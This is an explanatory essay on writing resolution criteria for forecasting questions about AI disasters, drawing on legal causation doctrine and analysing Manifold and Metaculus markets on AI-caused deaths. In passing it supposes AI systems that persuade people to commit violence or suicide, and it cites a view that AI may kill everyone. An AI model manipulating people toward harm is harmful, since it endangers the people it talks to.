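# How to define an AI disaster for forecasting: deciding which deaths an AI system caused

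## What a question about an AI disaster must settle

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability, such as "Will an AI disaster kill at least 100 people before 2040?" Researchers, funders and governments use the answers to compare risks that have no long record of past cases. Some forecasters state a probability and receive a score once the outcome is clear. Others trade in a prediction market, where a share in Yes pays one dollar (or one unit of play money) if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 20 cents roughly indicates a 20% chance, because traders who think the chance is higher will buy and push the price up.

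Someone must eventually look at what happened and resolve the question Yes or No, which determines forecasters' scores and traders' payouts. The written rules for this decision are called the resolution criteria, and the person, panel or platform that applies them is the resolver. Resolving a question about an election or a football match is mostly clerical. A question about an AI disaster is harder to resolve because people may agree that each death occurred and still dispute whether AI caused it.

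### The clairvoyance test

A standard check on a question's wording comes from Ronald Howard, who introduced the term "decision analysis" (Clemen and Kleinmuntz 2004, *From the Editors*). A clairvoyant who knows every future fact, down to the reading on every instrument, but who will not make judgement calls, should be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask where in London and how much rain. A version that passes is "Will the gauge at Heathrow collect at least 0.2 millimetres of rain tomorrow, midnight to midnight?"

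The question "Will AI kill 100 people?" badly fails the clairvoyant test. Suppose the clairvoyant foresees that forty hospitals will use a program that recommends doses of a blood thinner. In November 2039, an update introduces a fault that makes the program recommend overdoses. In December, the company's repair introduces a different fault with the same effect. Nurses confirm each dose on a screen. In all, 30,000 patients receive too much of the drug and 300 of them die, 240 before the new year and 60 after it. On the right dose, 200 of the 30,000 would have died over the same weeks.

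The clairvoyant has all the facts and still cannot answer. What is missing is seven choices that only the author of the question can make:

1. Which systems are AI. The program may have learned its doses from patient records, or a pharmacist may have typed them in as a table. Some people would call both AI.
2. What causal link the question requires. These patients were already ill, and the overdose may have been indispensable to a death, or the main reason for it, or one factor among several.
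3. What human involvement the question allows. Here a nurse approved every dose of a malfunctioning system, meaning one that behaved in a way its developers or operators did not intend. Elsewhere the system may work perfectly and a person may use it to cause harm, which is misuse.
4. Which deaths form one event. Under a same-source rule, a resolver adds together only the deaths from one AI fault or attack, and so would keep separate totals for November's fault and December's.
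5. How to count them. Three hundred patients died, but only 100 more than would have died on the right dose (the excess deaths, in the epidemiologist's term).
6. The time window. If the question closes at the end of 2039, 60 of the deaths fall outside it, although the faults that led to them fall inside.
7. Who decides. The hospitals, the company and a regulator may each publish a different account.

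These choices interact. If a resolver counts all 300 deaths, excluding the 60 from January still leaves 240, far above the threshold of 100. But if the resolver counts only the excess deaths, the total is exactly 100, and excluding even one death under the time window or the same-source rule brings it below the threshold.

The choice of a decider differs from the other choices because a clairvoyant would not need one. Real resolvers need one because they work from inquests and news reports, and a question can pass Howard's test even if no living person could ever find out the answer. Naming a decider can also fix wording that would otherwise fail the test. "Was AI the primary cause?" may have no factual answer, but "Will the panel rule that AI was the primary cause?" does have one. However, forecasters must then predict the panel's ruling as well as the disaster.

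Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running large forecasting tournaments, said in a class that Edge (2015) published that tournament questions have to be "rigorously resolvable", and that this precision makes them small, while policymakers care about big questions. He proposed asking a cluster of small questions around each big one. For AI disasters, a cluster could keep the death toll and the date constant and vary only the causal wording, so that readers could see how much the forecast depends on that wording.

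### But-for, contributing and primary causes

Most of the vocabulary for the causal link comes from law. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and it is attractive because it isolates whether the defendant's act made a difference.

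A but-for claim is precise only when it specifies the alternative, as Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation*. Their example is Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. Otherwise, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Similarly, without the dosing program, the hospitals might have used a printed chart or relied on tired doctors who also make mistakes. The program could be a but-for cause of a given death compared with the chart but not compared with the doctors. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for AI, which often replaces a person who would also have caused occasional deaths, so a careful question specifies it.

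The but-for test also fails when two causes are each enough on their own. In the standard example, two hunters independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only one hunter had fired, the victim would still have died, so under the test neither shot caused his death. In an AI version, a patient receives a fatal overdose, and an unrelated power cut stops the patient's ventilator at the moment the drug would have killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, courts almost always hold a defendant liable in such cases, even when the other sufficient cause was a natural event such as an avalanche.

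The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered a repair in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), and Richard Wright later gave it the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". List a set of conditions that together were enough for the death: the overdose, the patient's weight, the lack of an antidote. Leave the power cut off the list. The set is sufficient, and it stops being sufficient if one removes the overdose, so the overdose is a cause. The same reasoning, with a different list, makes the power cut a cause as well. (If the power cut had killed the patient before the drug took effect, lawyers would treat the power cut alone as the cause.)

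Honoré's 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records a serious objection to NESS. Knowing that a set of conditions is sufficient requires reliable generalisations about what follows from what, and critics say these hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. Diseases do not follow such settled patterns, and human decisions follow them even less. Many imaginable AI disasters depend on somebody's decision, so NESS will often be no easier to apply than the test it replaces. Question writers can avoid most of this trouble by stating that an AI system counts as a cause if it would have been enough by itself to cause the deaths, whatever else was happening.

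Requirements weaker or stronger than but-for causation are also common. A contributing cause is one of several causes, not necessarily the main one. Many questions about AI disasters require AI to be the primary cause, which is the one that somebody judges most important. This idea is much less well defined than it looks. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. "Smoking was a cause" and "air pollution was a cause" can both be true, and the probabilities of the two statements can add up to more than 1. The phrase "the cause" wrongly implies that only one of them can be true.

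The law offers little help in ranking causes, because courts seldom need to do it. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, explains that common-law courts normally hold everyone who contributed substantially to a harm responsible for all of it. The entry illustrates the difficulty of ranking with the collapse of the World Trade Center towers in 2001. Asked what brought them down, a physicist may talk about grades of steel and never mention hijackers, while a political scientist may do the reverse, and both would be correct. Philosophers have proposed ways to measure degrees of causation, such as asking which factor, if altered slightly, would have changed the outcome most, but it is hard to imagine a resolver doing this with an accident report. In practice, a question that depends on the primary cause leaves much of the answer to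 the judgment of whoever resolves it.

### When a person acts in between

An intervening human act is a free human decision between the AI's output and the harm, which may shift the cause to the human. *Causation Outside the Law* summarises the classic account, in which Hart and Honoré argued that courts borrow the distinction between causes and "mere conditions" from everyday judgement. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody names oxygen as the cause unless the room was supposed to contain none. A condition becomes a cause if it is abnormal in this way or if it is a human choice. The choice has to be "free, deliberate, and informed", a phrase that *Proof of Causation in Tort Law* associates with Hart and Honoré. When someone makes such a choice after the original act, lawyers say that it breaks the chain of causation.

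The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry lists the conditions under which a later person's act breaks the causal chain. That person must be a responsible agent, act voluntarily and without coercion, and cause the harm intentionally or sometimes recklessly; negligence is not enough. The earlier party must not have supplied the motive. Under these conditions, a nurse who recognises the overdose and gives it in order to kill the patient breaks the chain, but a nurse who clicks "confirm" without noticing the overdose does not, even if a more careful nurse would have noticed it.

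The condition about motive may matter most for AI. *Causation in the Law*, the entry on Gardner's website, suggests that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they merely give them an opportunity. An AI system that talks a person into violence has supplied a reason, while one that answers a technical question for someone who has already decided on an attack has supplied only an opportunity. Someone who applied the legal rule by analogy would more readily attribute the deaths to AI if the system had persuaded the attacker.

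Some critics of the doctrine say that its criteria are too vague to settle a contested case, and that courts should openly ask who should bear the risk. Others ask why a later contribution should cancel an earlier one. If a man stabs someone and the victim's ambulance then falls from a collapsing bridge, the stabbing is still the reason the victim was in the ambulance. These objections have force against Hart and Honoré's doctrine as a theory of causation, but they matter less when it serves as a rule in resolution criteria, because the question writer only has to pick a rule and state it. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds good support for abnormality and choice as descriptions of how people judge causes. If the criteria state no rule, a resolver will therefore probably tend to blame the nurse who acted deliberately, whether or not that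 is the right view.

### Deaths that nobody can trace

It may be impossible to say which of the 300 patients died of the overdose and which of their illness. Epidemiologists meet this problem constantly, with smoking and radiation for example, and their usual tool is the probability of causation: the chance that an exposure caused a particular death, estimated from how much it raises risk in a group. The common formula is

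PC = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. In the hospital case the risk with the overdose is 300 in 30,000 and the risk without it is 200 in 30,000, so RR = 1.5 and PC = 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. Put another way, two of every three deaths would have happened anyway. A third of 300 is 100 deaths.

When RR is 2, the formula gives one half, and American courts have used a relative risk of 2 as a threshold for "more likely than not". *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on the legal blog Tortini, collects such rulings. In *Padgett v. United States* (1982), a federal court in Texas held that a relative risk of 2 or more made it more likely than not that a vaccine had caused a case of the nerve disorder GBS. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), a court in Missouri held that a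 relative risk of 2 or less meant the exposure was not the probable cause.

A resolver who borrowed this threshold would count none of the 300 patients, because the probability for each is one third, even though adding up the probabilities gives 100.

The one-third figure is also uncertain. Dawid and colleagues show that even excellent data give only a range for the probability of causation, with the formula giving the bottom of the range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the exposure. Blood thinners, for example, cause bleeding but prevent clots. The overdose may have killed 100 patients by bleeding and saved no one, or it may have killed all 300 and saved 200 others who would have died of clots on the right dose. Either way, there are 300 deaths where one would expect 200. The formula is exact only if the exposure never saves anybody and the comparison between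 the groups is fair. A relative risk above 2 therefore supports the inference in *Padgett*, but one below 2 does not show that causation is improbable, so *Manko* went too far. Information about the mechanism can narrow the range. In this case, post-mortems that distinguish bleeding from clots would help a lot.

A further objection, from the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, is that the formula counts extra deaths but can miss deaths that the exposure hastened. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that courts count an exposure as a contributory cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. Suppose that, besides the 100 extra deaths, another 100 of the patients who died would have died in the same weeks without the overdose, but some days later. The overdose then contributed to 200 deaths, and the true probability of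 causation is two thirds, twice what the formula gives.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the point with two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later but before the study ends. B and B's twin both survive. Half of each group has died by the end, so the relative risk (RR) is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure shortened A's life.

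Not everyone agrees that this is an error. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that the effect biases relative risk in the defendant's favour, but also that an exposure which accelerates an outcome does not necessarily cause it, if the person was already "doomed". Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) offers a practical reply, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate relative risk within specific time windows after first exposure. This works for the four people. If the study closes after A's death and before the twin's, one exposed person has died and no unexposed person has, so the probability of causation rises from zero to one. But the result now depends on when the analyst closes the window.

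This difficulty is unavoidable for deaths, unlike for most diseases. Everybody dies, so every killing hastens a death, and over a long enough period the relative risk of death from any poison is 1. Anyone writing resolution criteria that count hastened deaths needs to say how much earlier a death must come. If the dosing program causes a patient to die on Monday instead of Friday, the patient is a victim by the courts' definition but adds nothing to the month's excess deaths.

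## The "AI disaster" markets on Manifold, clause by clause

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, called mana, on questions that any user can write. A user named ScroogeMcDuck has written two series of questions about AI disasters. One has the form "Does an AI disaster kill at least N people before 2029?" and the other has a 2040 deadline. The 2040 series has eight markets with the same resolution criteria, and N rises in tenfold steps from 100 to one billion.

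ScroogeMcDuck explained the purpose of the markets in a post, *The curve of AI death*. Manifold already had many markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity, but their prices were not very informative. Traders who correctly bet on extinction would not be alive to collect, and those who bet against it must wait years for a small return. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, which lists similar questions, called such markets "mana-weighted polls". Markets on smaller disasters mostly avoid the problem of winners being unable to collect, because nearly every trader would survive a disaster that killed 10,000 people. Together, the eight markets also form a curve showing how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

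### The wording

The description of Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* explains the title almost word by word. The causal requirement comes under "Does": "the main cause must have been the AI, not external circumstance." Somebody therefore has to rank the causes, and the phrase about external circumstance helps only a little. Suppose a river floods, an AI warning system issues no alert, and 400 people drown. The flood is plainly external to the AI. But the system was there to warn of floods, and on Hart and Honoré's account the abnormal event is the missing alert.

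The word "an" means that the deaths must come from the same source, such as a glitch, a misfire or an AI attack. Deaths that accumulate over time count if they credibly come from the same AI problem. For example, if one fault in a company's self-driving software kills two people a week for a year, the 104 deaths meet the lowest threshold. They would not meet it if they came from dozens of different faults.

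The number of "problems" depends on how broadly the resolver describes them. In the hospital example, the company introduced December's fault while repairing November's, so a resolver could defend counting them as one problem or two. The count is similarly unclear when two companies build products on the same model and both products inherit its flaw.

The definition of "AI" is nearly circular. The disaster must be caused by a system, or several systems, "that relied on artificial intelligence for its decisions", which doesn't help decide whether a pharmacist's table of doses is AI. But the word "decisions" would probably exclude deaths caused by an ordinary program that an AI wrote, because the program follows fixed rules and has no AI running in it. A similar case came up in the comments on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, where a trader wondered whether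 a chatbot had written the CrowdStrike bug that crashed computers around the world in 2024. Someone replied that they were reluctant to blame AI fully if a human had reviewed and submitted the code.

To qualify as a "disaster", the event must involve something that "most smart people would say is malicious, reckless, or poor judgement". This excludes deaths that follow from good decisions by an AI. If a system allocates ten ventilators among thirty patients and doctors endorse its choices, the patients who go without are not victims of an AI disaster. Sensible decisions based on false information are harder to classify. Suppose a broken sensor shows that a bridge is sound, an AI sends a train across it, and the bridge collapses, killing hundreds. The clause does not state whether to judge the AI's decision by the information it had or by the result, and people who already know about the deaths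 may be quick to find poor judgement.

Two further clauses deal with the death count, and they conflict. The "kill" clause requires that the victims have died, so injury or poisoning is not enough. The "at least" clause includes ongoing deaths in the total, "with the best available estimate", and gives the example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. Suppose this happens in 2038, two million people die before 2040, and scientists expect another ten million to die by 2060. The market on ten million deaths resolves Yes if the estimate may cover future deaths, but it resolves No, or perhaps stays open, if the victims must already have died.

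Under the deadline clause, the market resolves No in January 2040 if the disaster has not happened, and otherwise resolves Yes "whenever there is a consensus that it happened". That wording sensibly allows for a disaster in December 2039 that investigators take two years to understand. But it has no provision for a disaster that did happen but that people dispute for decades, so the market might never resolve under its own rules.

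### Orders from an authorised human

The conduct clause excludes deaths if the AI was correctly obeying a person "who we agree was authorized to give those orders".

The exception changes the result only when obeying an order was malicious, reckless or poor judgement by the AI, and the person who gave the order was entitled to give it. If nobody thinks that obeying was bad conduct in any of these ways, the market already resolves No under the main part of the clause. Three invented cases, each with 150 deaths, show how this works.

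Suppose a lawful commander orders a fleet of AI-controlled drones to destroy an enemy ammunition depot. The drones hit only the depot, and 150 soldiers die. The answer is No, because the order was authorised and the system followed it correctly. The answer is less clear if the order left the timing to the system, and the system chose an hour when a civilian convoy was passing, so the strike killed civilians in the convoy. One resolver could call this correct obedience, since the order did not mention convoys. Another could say that following an order correctly includes taking ordinary care.

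In the second case, a thief steals the commander's credentials and orders the same fleet to fire on a crowd. The thief was not authorised, so the exception does not apply. For the market to resolve Yes, AI must still be the main cause, and its conduct must still be bad. The thief chose freely to kill, which on the classic legal account breaks the chain of causation, and the drones followed an order that appeared valid. The criteria contain no general rule about misuse, so the outcome depends on the resolver's view of the drones. A resolver who thinks that a weapon should refuse to fire on a crowd, whoever gives the order, could still say Yes, while one who thinks of the drones as a stolen gun would say No.

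In the third case, the manager of a city's waterworks is entitled to operate the AI that controls the plant. To save money, the manager orders it to halve the disinfectant. The AI complies, and 150 people die of infections. Whether the exception applies depends on what "authorized to give those orders" means. If it refers to the person's role, the manager was authorized to set the dose and the deaths do not count, however reckless it was for the AI to comply. If it refers to the content of the order, the exception does not apply, because nobody is authorized to order unsafe water. The resolver must then decide whether the AI or the manager was the main cause.

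The words "those orders" slightly favour the reading based on content, since they tie the authority to the particular instruction. But under that reading the exception would rarely make a difference. It matters only for orders that it is reckless to obey, and usually nobody is entitled to give such an order. Under the reading based on role, the exception would make a difference more often, but it would also excuse an AI that knowingly helps a reckless employer to kill people. ScroogeMcDuck's text does not specify which reading is meant.

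Other Manifold markets use different criteria. The market about $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths counts a disaster if a human only asks for it and the AI does the planning. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risks and ignored them, so the waterworks probably would not count.

### Who "we" are

The exception applies only if "we agree" that the human was authorised. "We" might mean ScroogeMcDuck and the traders, but traders hold opposite bets and so have a reason not to agree. It might instead mean the public, or informed opinion, in which case it overlaps with the "most smart people" who judge the AI's conduct and with the "consensus" that the disaster happened. The difference matters when authority is disputed. After a coup, two governments may each claim command of the same drones, and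 foreign states may recognise either one, so whether a general's order counts as authorised would depend on who "we" are.

According to Manifold's FAQ, a market's creator resolves it and may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Under Manifold's guidance for moderators, this means they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If there is room for interpretation and the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but must not change the resolution. Either answer in the waterworks case is defensible, so "we agree" would in practice mean that ScroogeMcDuck agrees.

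That holds only if ScroogeMcDuck is still active, and 2040 is a long way off. Under the moderators' guidance, creators count as inactive if they have not bet, commented or made a market in the past two weeks. If an inactive creator's criteria are hard to interpret, three moderators must all agree on a reading. If they cannot, they cancel the market and traders get their mana back. A trader in the 2040 series is therefore betting partly on AI and partly on the judgment of ScroogeMcDuck, or of three moderators who are not yet known.

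### The pathogen question

A trader named Jonathan Ray found the most important gap soon after the series opened. He asked whether a pandemic with more than ten million deaths would count if a virology laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen that started it. ScroogeMcDuck replied: "I haven't actually decided this yet". The reply went on to list three factors that would move the verdict:

- The easier it is to point to a blunder by the laboratory's workers or managers, the less the pandemic counts as an AI disaster.
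- The worse the laboratory's general safety record, the less of the blame goes to the AI.
- The more the AI's contribution explains how infectious and deadly the pathogen is, the more the pandemic counts.

These factors are reasonable to consider. A laboratory's bad safety record does not make the AI's work any less dangerous, but it is evidence about what would have happened without AI, because a careless laboratory would probably have let something escape sooner or later. The human factors therefore help explain why there was an outbreak, and the third factor helps explain why it killed so many.

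Both explanations can be complete at once. For example, a technician at a laboratory with a terrible safety record might ignore an alarm and let a pathogen escape. The pathogen kills 12 million people, but would have killed 50,000 without the AI's design work. The first two factors strongly support No, while the third strongly supports Yes. ScroogeMcDuck said that the answer would depend partly on what people found out about the event, but gave no weights for the factors, so the answer in this example is unclear even though all the facts are known.

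The reply also did not mention the order exception. If the laboratory's scientists were entitled to ask for the design and the AI supplied it correctly, a resolver who looks only at the scientists' role must answer No, regardless of the three factors. ScroogeMcDuck considered the question open, and so either reads the exception more narrowly or had not thought of applying it.

This undecided case matters most for the markets with high thresholds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, commented on a similar Manifold market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought that in most futures with that many deaths, AI killed everyone, and that the most likely way for AI to kill half a billion people and leave Manifold working was for somebody to build a pandemic with an AI short of superintelligence. He then asked,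 "Would that even count?" If he is right, such pandemics make up much of the chance of a disaster that traders in the high-threshold markets could collect on. Two traders might agree that there is a 4% chance of an AI killing ten million people by its own actions, and a further 14% chance of a pandemic on that scale from an AI-designed pathogen. If only one of them thinks the pandemic counts, that trader would price the market at 18% and the other would price it at 4%.

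In *The curve of AI death*, ScroogeMcDuck admits that it is "shameful" for a market maker to leave big ambiguities, describes synthetic plagues as a massive risk, and promises to refine the rules when time allows. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warned that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely they are to drift from the headline question that people wanted answered. That is a fair warning about long lists of exceptions, but it hardly applies here, because one sentence saying whether AI-designed pathogens count would have removed the largest doubt in the series.

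### The prices

The table shows the prices of the 2040 series in April 2025. These prices are more than a year and a half old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so they are a record of what a few people thought at the time. The last column shows the probabilities that a standard statistical pattern for disasters would give if the market's 78% for the smallest toll were correct.

| Deaths, at least | Price, April 2025 | Power law starting from 78% |
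|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 5% |
| 1 million | 25% | 1.5% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.15% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.05% |

The pattern is a power law, which ScroogeMcDuck recommended as a starting point for thinking about deaths from AI. In a power law, small events are common and a few huge ones account for much of the total. Wars are an example. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed more than 16 million. The steepness depends on an exponent, α. The chance that an event is larger than N falls in proportion to

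N^−(α − 1)

For the largest wars between states, α is about 1.53. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports 1.51 for earthquakes, 1.65 for storms and 1.48 for disasters of all kinds. If α is 1.5, raising the threshold tenfold makes an event about 3.2 times rarer (the square root of ten).

The last column applies this to AI. If disasters strike independently, a 78% chance of at least one with 100 deaths implies an expected number of about 1.5 before 2040. Dividing that number by 3.2 at each step and converting back to the chance of at least one gives the other figures. The calculation is rough, partly because the fit for wars covers only those with at least 7,061 battle deaths and may not extend down to 100. But starting from the market's 36% for 10,000 deaths would raise the last figure only to about 0.14%, still a fiftieth of the market price.

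So the market's curve is much flatter than the record of other disasters. Traders may have had a good reason for this. ScroogeMcDuck thought the curve for AI could be "spikier" than a normal power law because events would move faster, and anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view expects large disasters to be nearly as likely as medium ones. But the flatness could equally come from a lack of trading, and the 2029 series gives reason to suspect this.

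At one point, the 2029 market on 1,000 deaths stood at 55% and the one on 10,000 deaths stood at 56%. These prices were inconsistent, because every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. If a winning share paid 100, a trader could have bought Yes in the first market for 55 and No in the second for 44, for a total of 99. Yes would pay if a disaster reached 1,000 deaths, and No would pay if none reached 10,000, so at least one share would pay, and both would if the worst disaster fell in between. The trader could not lose if the resolver treated the two markets consistently, but in most outcomes would earn only about 1% after waiting years, which was apparently too little to interest anyone.

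There is a larger contradiction between the two series. A disaster before 2029 is also a disaster before 2040, so the 2040 probability for any death toll should be at least as high as the 2029 probability. For 10,000 deaths, the 2040 probability was 36% and the 2029 probability was 56%. The readings may come from different weeks, so opinion could have shifted, but a drop of at least 20 points would need some explanation.

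Few people were trading in these markets. In April 2025, the 2040 market on ten million deaths had nine traders and 262 mana of trading. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have moved the price a long way. In the 2029 series, the market on 100,000 deaths had 28 traders, and most of the others had fewer than 15. Manifold's *Calibration* page, which compares past prices with outcomes, quotes a finding that 16 traders should be enough for good predictions, and adds that in Manifold's own data accuracy stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. The ten million market falls just short of that range.

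The long wait is probably a worse problem than the number of traders. Someone certain that no AI disaster would kill a billion people could have bought No at 93 to collect 100 in January 2040, a return of about half a per cent a year. Even they had little reason to push the price down from 7%. ScroogeMcDuck had made the same complaint about extinction markets.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis of resolved markets, supports this suspicion. It compared market prices with the forecasts of someone who knew only how often markets of a given kind resolve Yes. Three days after opening, prices in markets that would take a year or more to resolve were essentially no more accurate than those forecasts, and early prices were too high by about 8 percentage points on average. A reader objected that the analysis had selected markets by their final number of traders and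 their resolution date, which nobody knows in advance. The author accepted the point and decided to withdraw the post, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The sample also includes no market that ran for fifteen years, because Manifold has not existed that long.

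## Other question wordings and the deaths each would count

ScroogeMcDuck's series is one of several attempts to estimate the probability of an AI disaster, and the others use quite different rules. An invented accident shows how much the rules matter. A city asks an AI system to design a road bridge, and the system underestimates the load on one joint. A licensed engineer checks and approves the design without noticing the mistake. Construction takes two years. In 2029 the bridge collapses, killing 120 people and causing $50 million of damage. A competent human designer would not have made the mistake.

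### Malfunctions and requests

Two questions on Metaculus, a platform that scores forecasts instead of taking bets, are about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, in 2021 dollars, and the other requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Both require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and both exclude events that a human ordered the AI to cause or that came from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

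A 2021 draft, posted for comment in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, asked only about an event "precipitated by AI". One reader brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that people blame for more than 100 deaths. The reader did not think MCAS was AI, but asked how much AI a similar system would need to contain before its crashes counted. The reader also wanted the question to separate AI that proves untrustworthy from AI that performs reasonably well but that people use badly. The published wording, which adds the word "malfunction", counts untrustworthy AI and leaves out most accidents in which people used adequate AI badly.

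Whether the bridge collapse counts depends on how carefully the engineer checked the design. If the engineer made the usual checks and the error was hard to see, the AI malfunctioned and the 120 deaths are enough for the lower threshold. If the engineer approved the design without opening the calculations, the collapse came from negligence and does not count. This exclusion could remove many cases, because investigators of a fatal accident can usually find someone who should have been more careful. "Unexpectedly" is also open to argument, because people who use AI for design work expect occasional mistakes, even though nobody expected this particular mistake in this joint.

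Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold market on $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths counts an incident only if it is a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI (a but-for test). The market has no exclusion for negligence. Its qualifying examples include the collapse of a building designed by an AI, with no condition about who approved the plans, so the bridge almost certainly counts.

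The remaining doubt is whether the AI is of a kind that counts. Eterevsky requires a "sufficiently advanced" model and rules out traditional software bugs and simple, narrow models, such as those that recognise printed text. A general-purpose model that designed the whole bridge would qualify, but a program trained only to choose the size of steel joints might not, even if the same error killed the same people.

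Eterevsky converts deaths into money at $10 million each and adds them to the other damage, so the bridge counts as $1.25 billion. Metaculus sets separate thresholds for deaths and damage. An accident with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage would total $1.1 billion by Eterevsky's method and pass that threshold, but it would reach neither of Metaculus's.

The two platforms also differ on misuse. Under a clarification that Eterevsky made in February 2025, a city blackout counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the person plans the attack and uses the AI only as a research assistant. Metaculus would exclude the blackout either way, because a human ordered it. Eterevsky intends to cancel the market over propaganda campaigns that fall somewhere between a human's work and an AI's.

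One of Eterevsky's examples is hard to reconcile with the market's rules. The market requires a single event and excludes cumulative damage from several incidents. Yet a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide would qualify, although the deaths would presumably happen in different places over months. The example fits only if the "event" is the fault in the chatbot, not any particular death, which amounts to a same-source rule. Under that rule, 100 deaths from one fault in a company's self-driving software should qualify too, but a trader who read only the sentence about single events would have assumed that they would not.

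### Fault and blame

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote a set of forecasting questions about AI in 2024, and a Manifold user turned one of them into a market. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, users predict the largest harm that an AI system will cause within any three days by 2027. AI must be the primary cause, and Carlini suggests deciding this by asking who is "legally (or morally) at fault".

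Carlini uses a bridge as an illustration. If an AI designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, deaths in a collapse count. If a human engineer works with an AI that is known to be fallible, then reviews the design and signs it off, the fault is the engineer's. Under this rule, none of the 120 deaths in the invented bridge collapse would count, even if the engineer was careful and the mistake nearly invisible. Metaculus would count all 120 in that case.

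The rule is easy to apply because signatures are recorded, but it can hide a growing reliance on AI. If engineers come to approve hundreds of AI designs a week because the designs are nearly always right, a signature will indicate less and less human review, yet the forecast will still count every collapse as human-caused.

Fault is also hard to apply to a machine. Courts hold people and companies liable, not software, so on a strictly legal reading an AI system would never be at fault. Carlini plainly did not intend that reading, because Carlini counts deaths for which a self-driving car was at fault. The wording probably means that an AI system is at fault if a court would blame a human who had done the same thing.

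The three-day window excludes slow disasters. In the hospital example, 240 patients died over roughly two months before the new year. If those deaths came at a steady rate, only about a dozen fell within any three days.

Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* leaves the judgement of cause to an official body or a major news organisation, which must publish a finding by the end of 2035 that a deployed AI system was "a primary cause" of at least 1,000 deaths. The word "a" allows a human to be another primary cause. A finding is excluded only if it attributes the deaths solely to human error or non-AI equipment.

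The market's concept of harm comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose category "loss of life" covers accidental and deliberate deaths from the use or misuse of a technology, so a death can count without a malfunction or bad intent. One trader bought Yes and linked to a *New York Times* article on AI weapons in Ukraine, commenting that they seem likely to kill more than 1,000 people in ten years. That argument is reasonable under this wording, even if every weapon hits the soldiers its operators chose. The exception for authorised orders in ScroogeMcDuck's series would probably exclude the same deaths.

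The bridge collapse kills too few people for this market. If the same design flaw brought down ten bridges and killed 1,200 people, the flaw would clearly link the collapses. It is less clear that the AI would have taken part in the "operational chain of events", as the rules require. The examples in the rules are an AI that controls a vehicle or weapon, and one that gives a decision such as "safe to proceed" which people then follow. A design finished two years before anyone drove across the bridge does not sound operational, but telling an engineer that a joint can bear its load is much like telling a driver that it is safe to proceed.

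Deciding which deaths to add together is harder. The market's rules require "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents". In December 2025 a trader asked whether the deaths would count if a large fleet of self-driving cars was safer than human drivers but still had occasional fatal crashes, which eventually killed more than 1,000 people. The market's creator said yes.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the rule. Suppose one of a company's cars fails to recognise a lorry in 2029 and another, in a different country, brakes too late for a cyclist in 2033. Neither crash led to the other, and the company has rewritten its software several times in between. Only the company's name connects them. If the two crashes form a clearly linked chain, so do all the unrelated wrong answers a medical chatbot gives patients over a decade. The market would then measure how widely people use AI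 at least as much as how dangerous it is.

The creator's answer still required somebody to blame the AI. Investigators usually report on one crash at a time, and a thousand reports of one death each do not amount to a finding about 1,000 deaths, so someone would have to publish the total. A newspaper could probably compile it from public records in an afternoon. The outcome might therefore depend on whether an editor thought the total was worth publishing.

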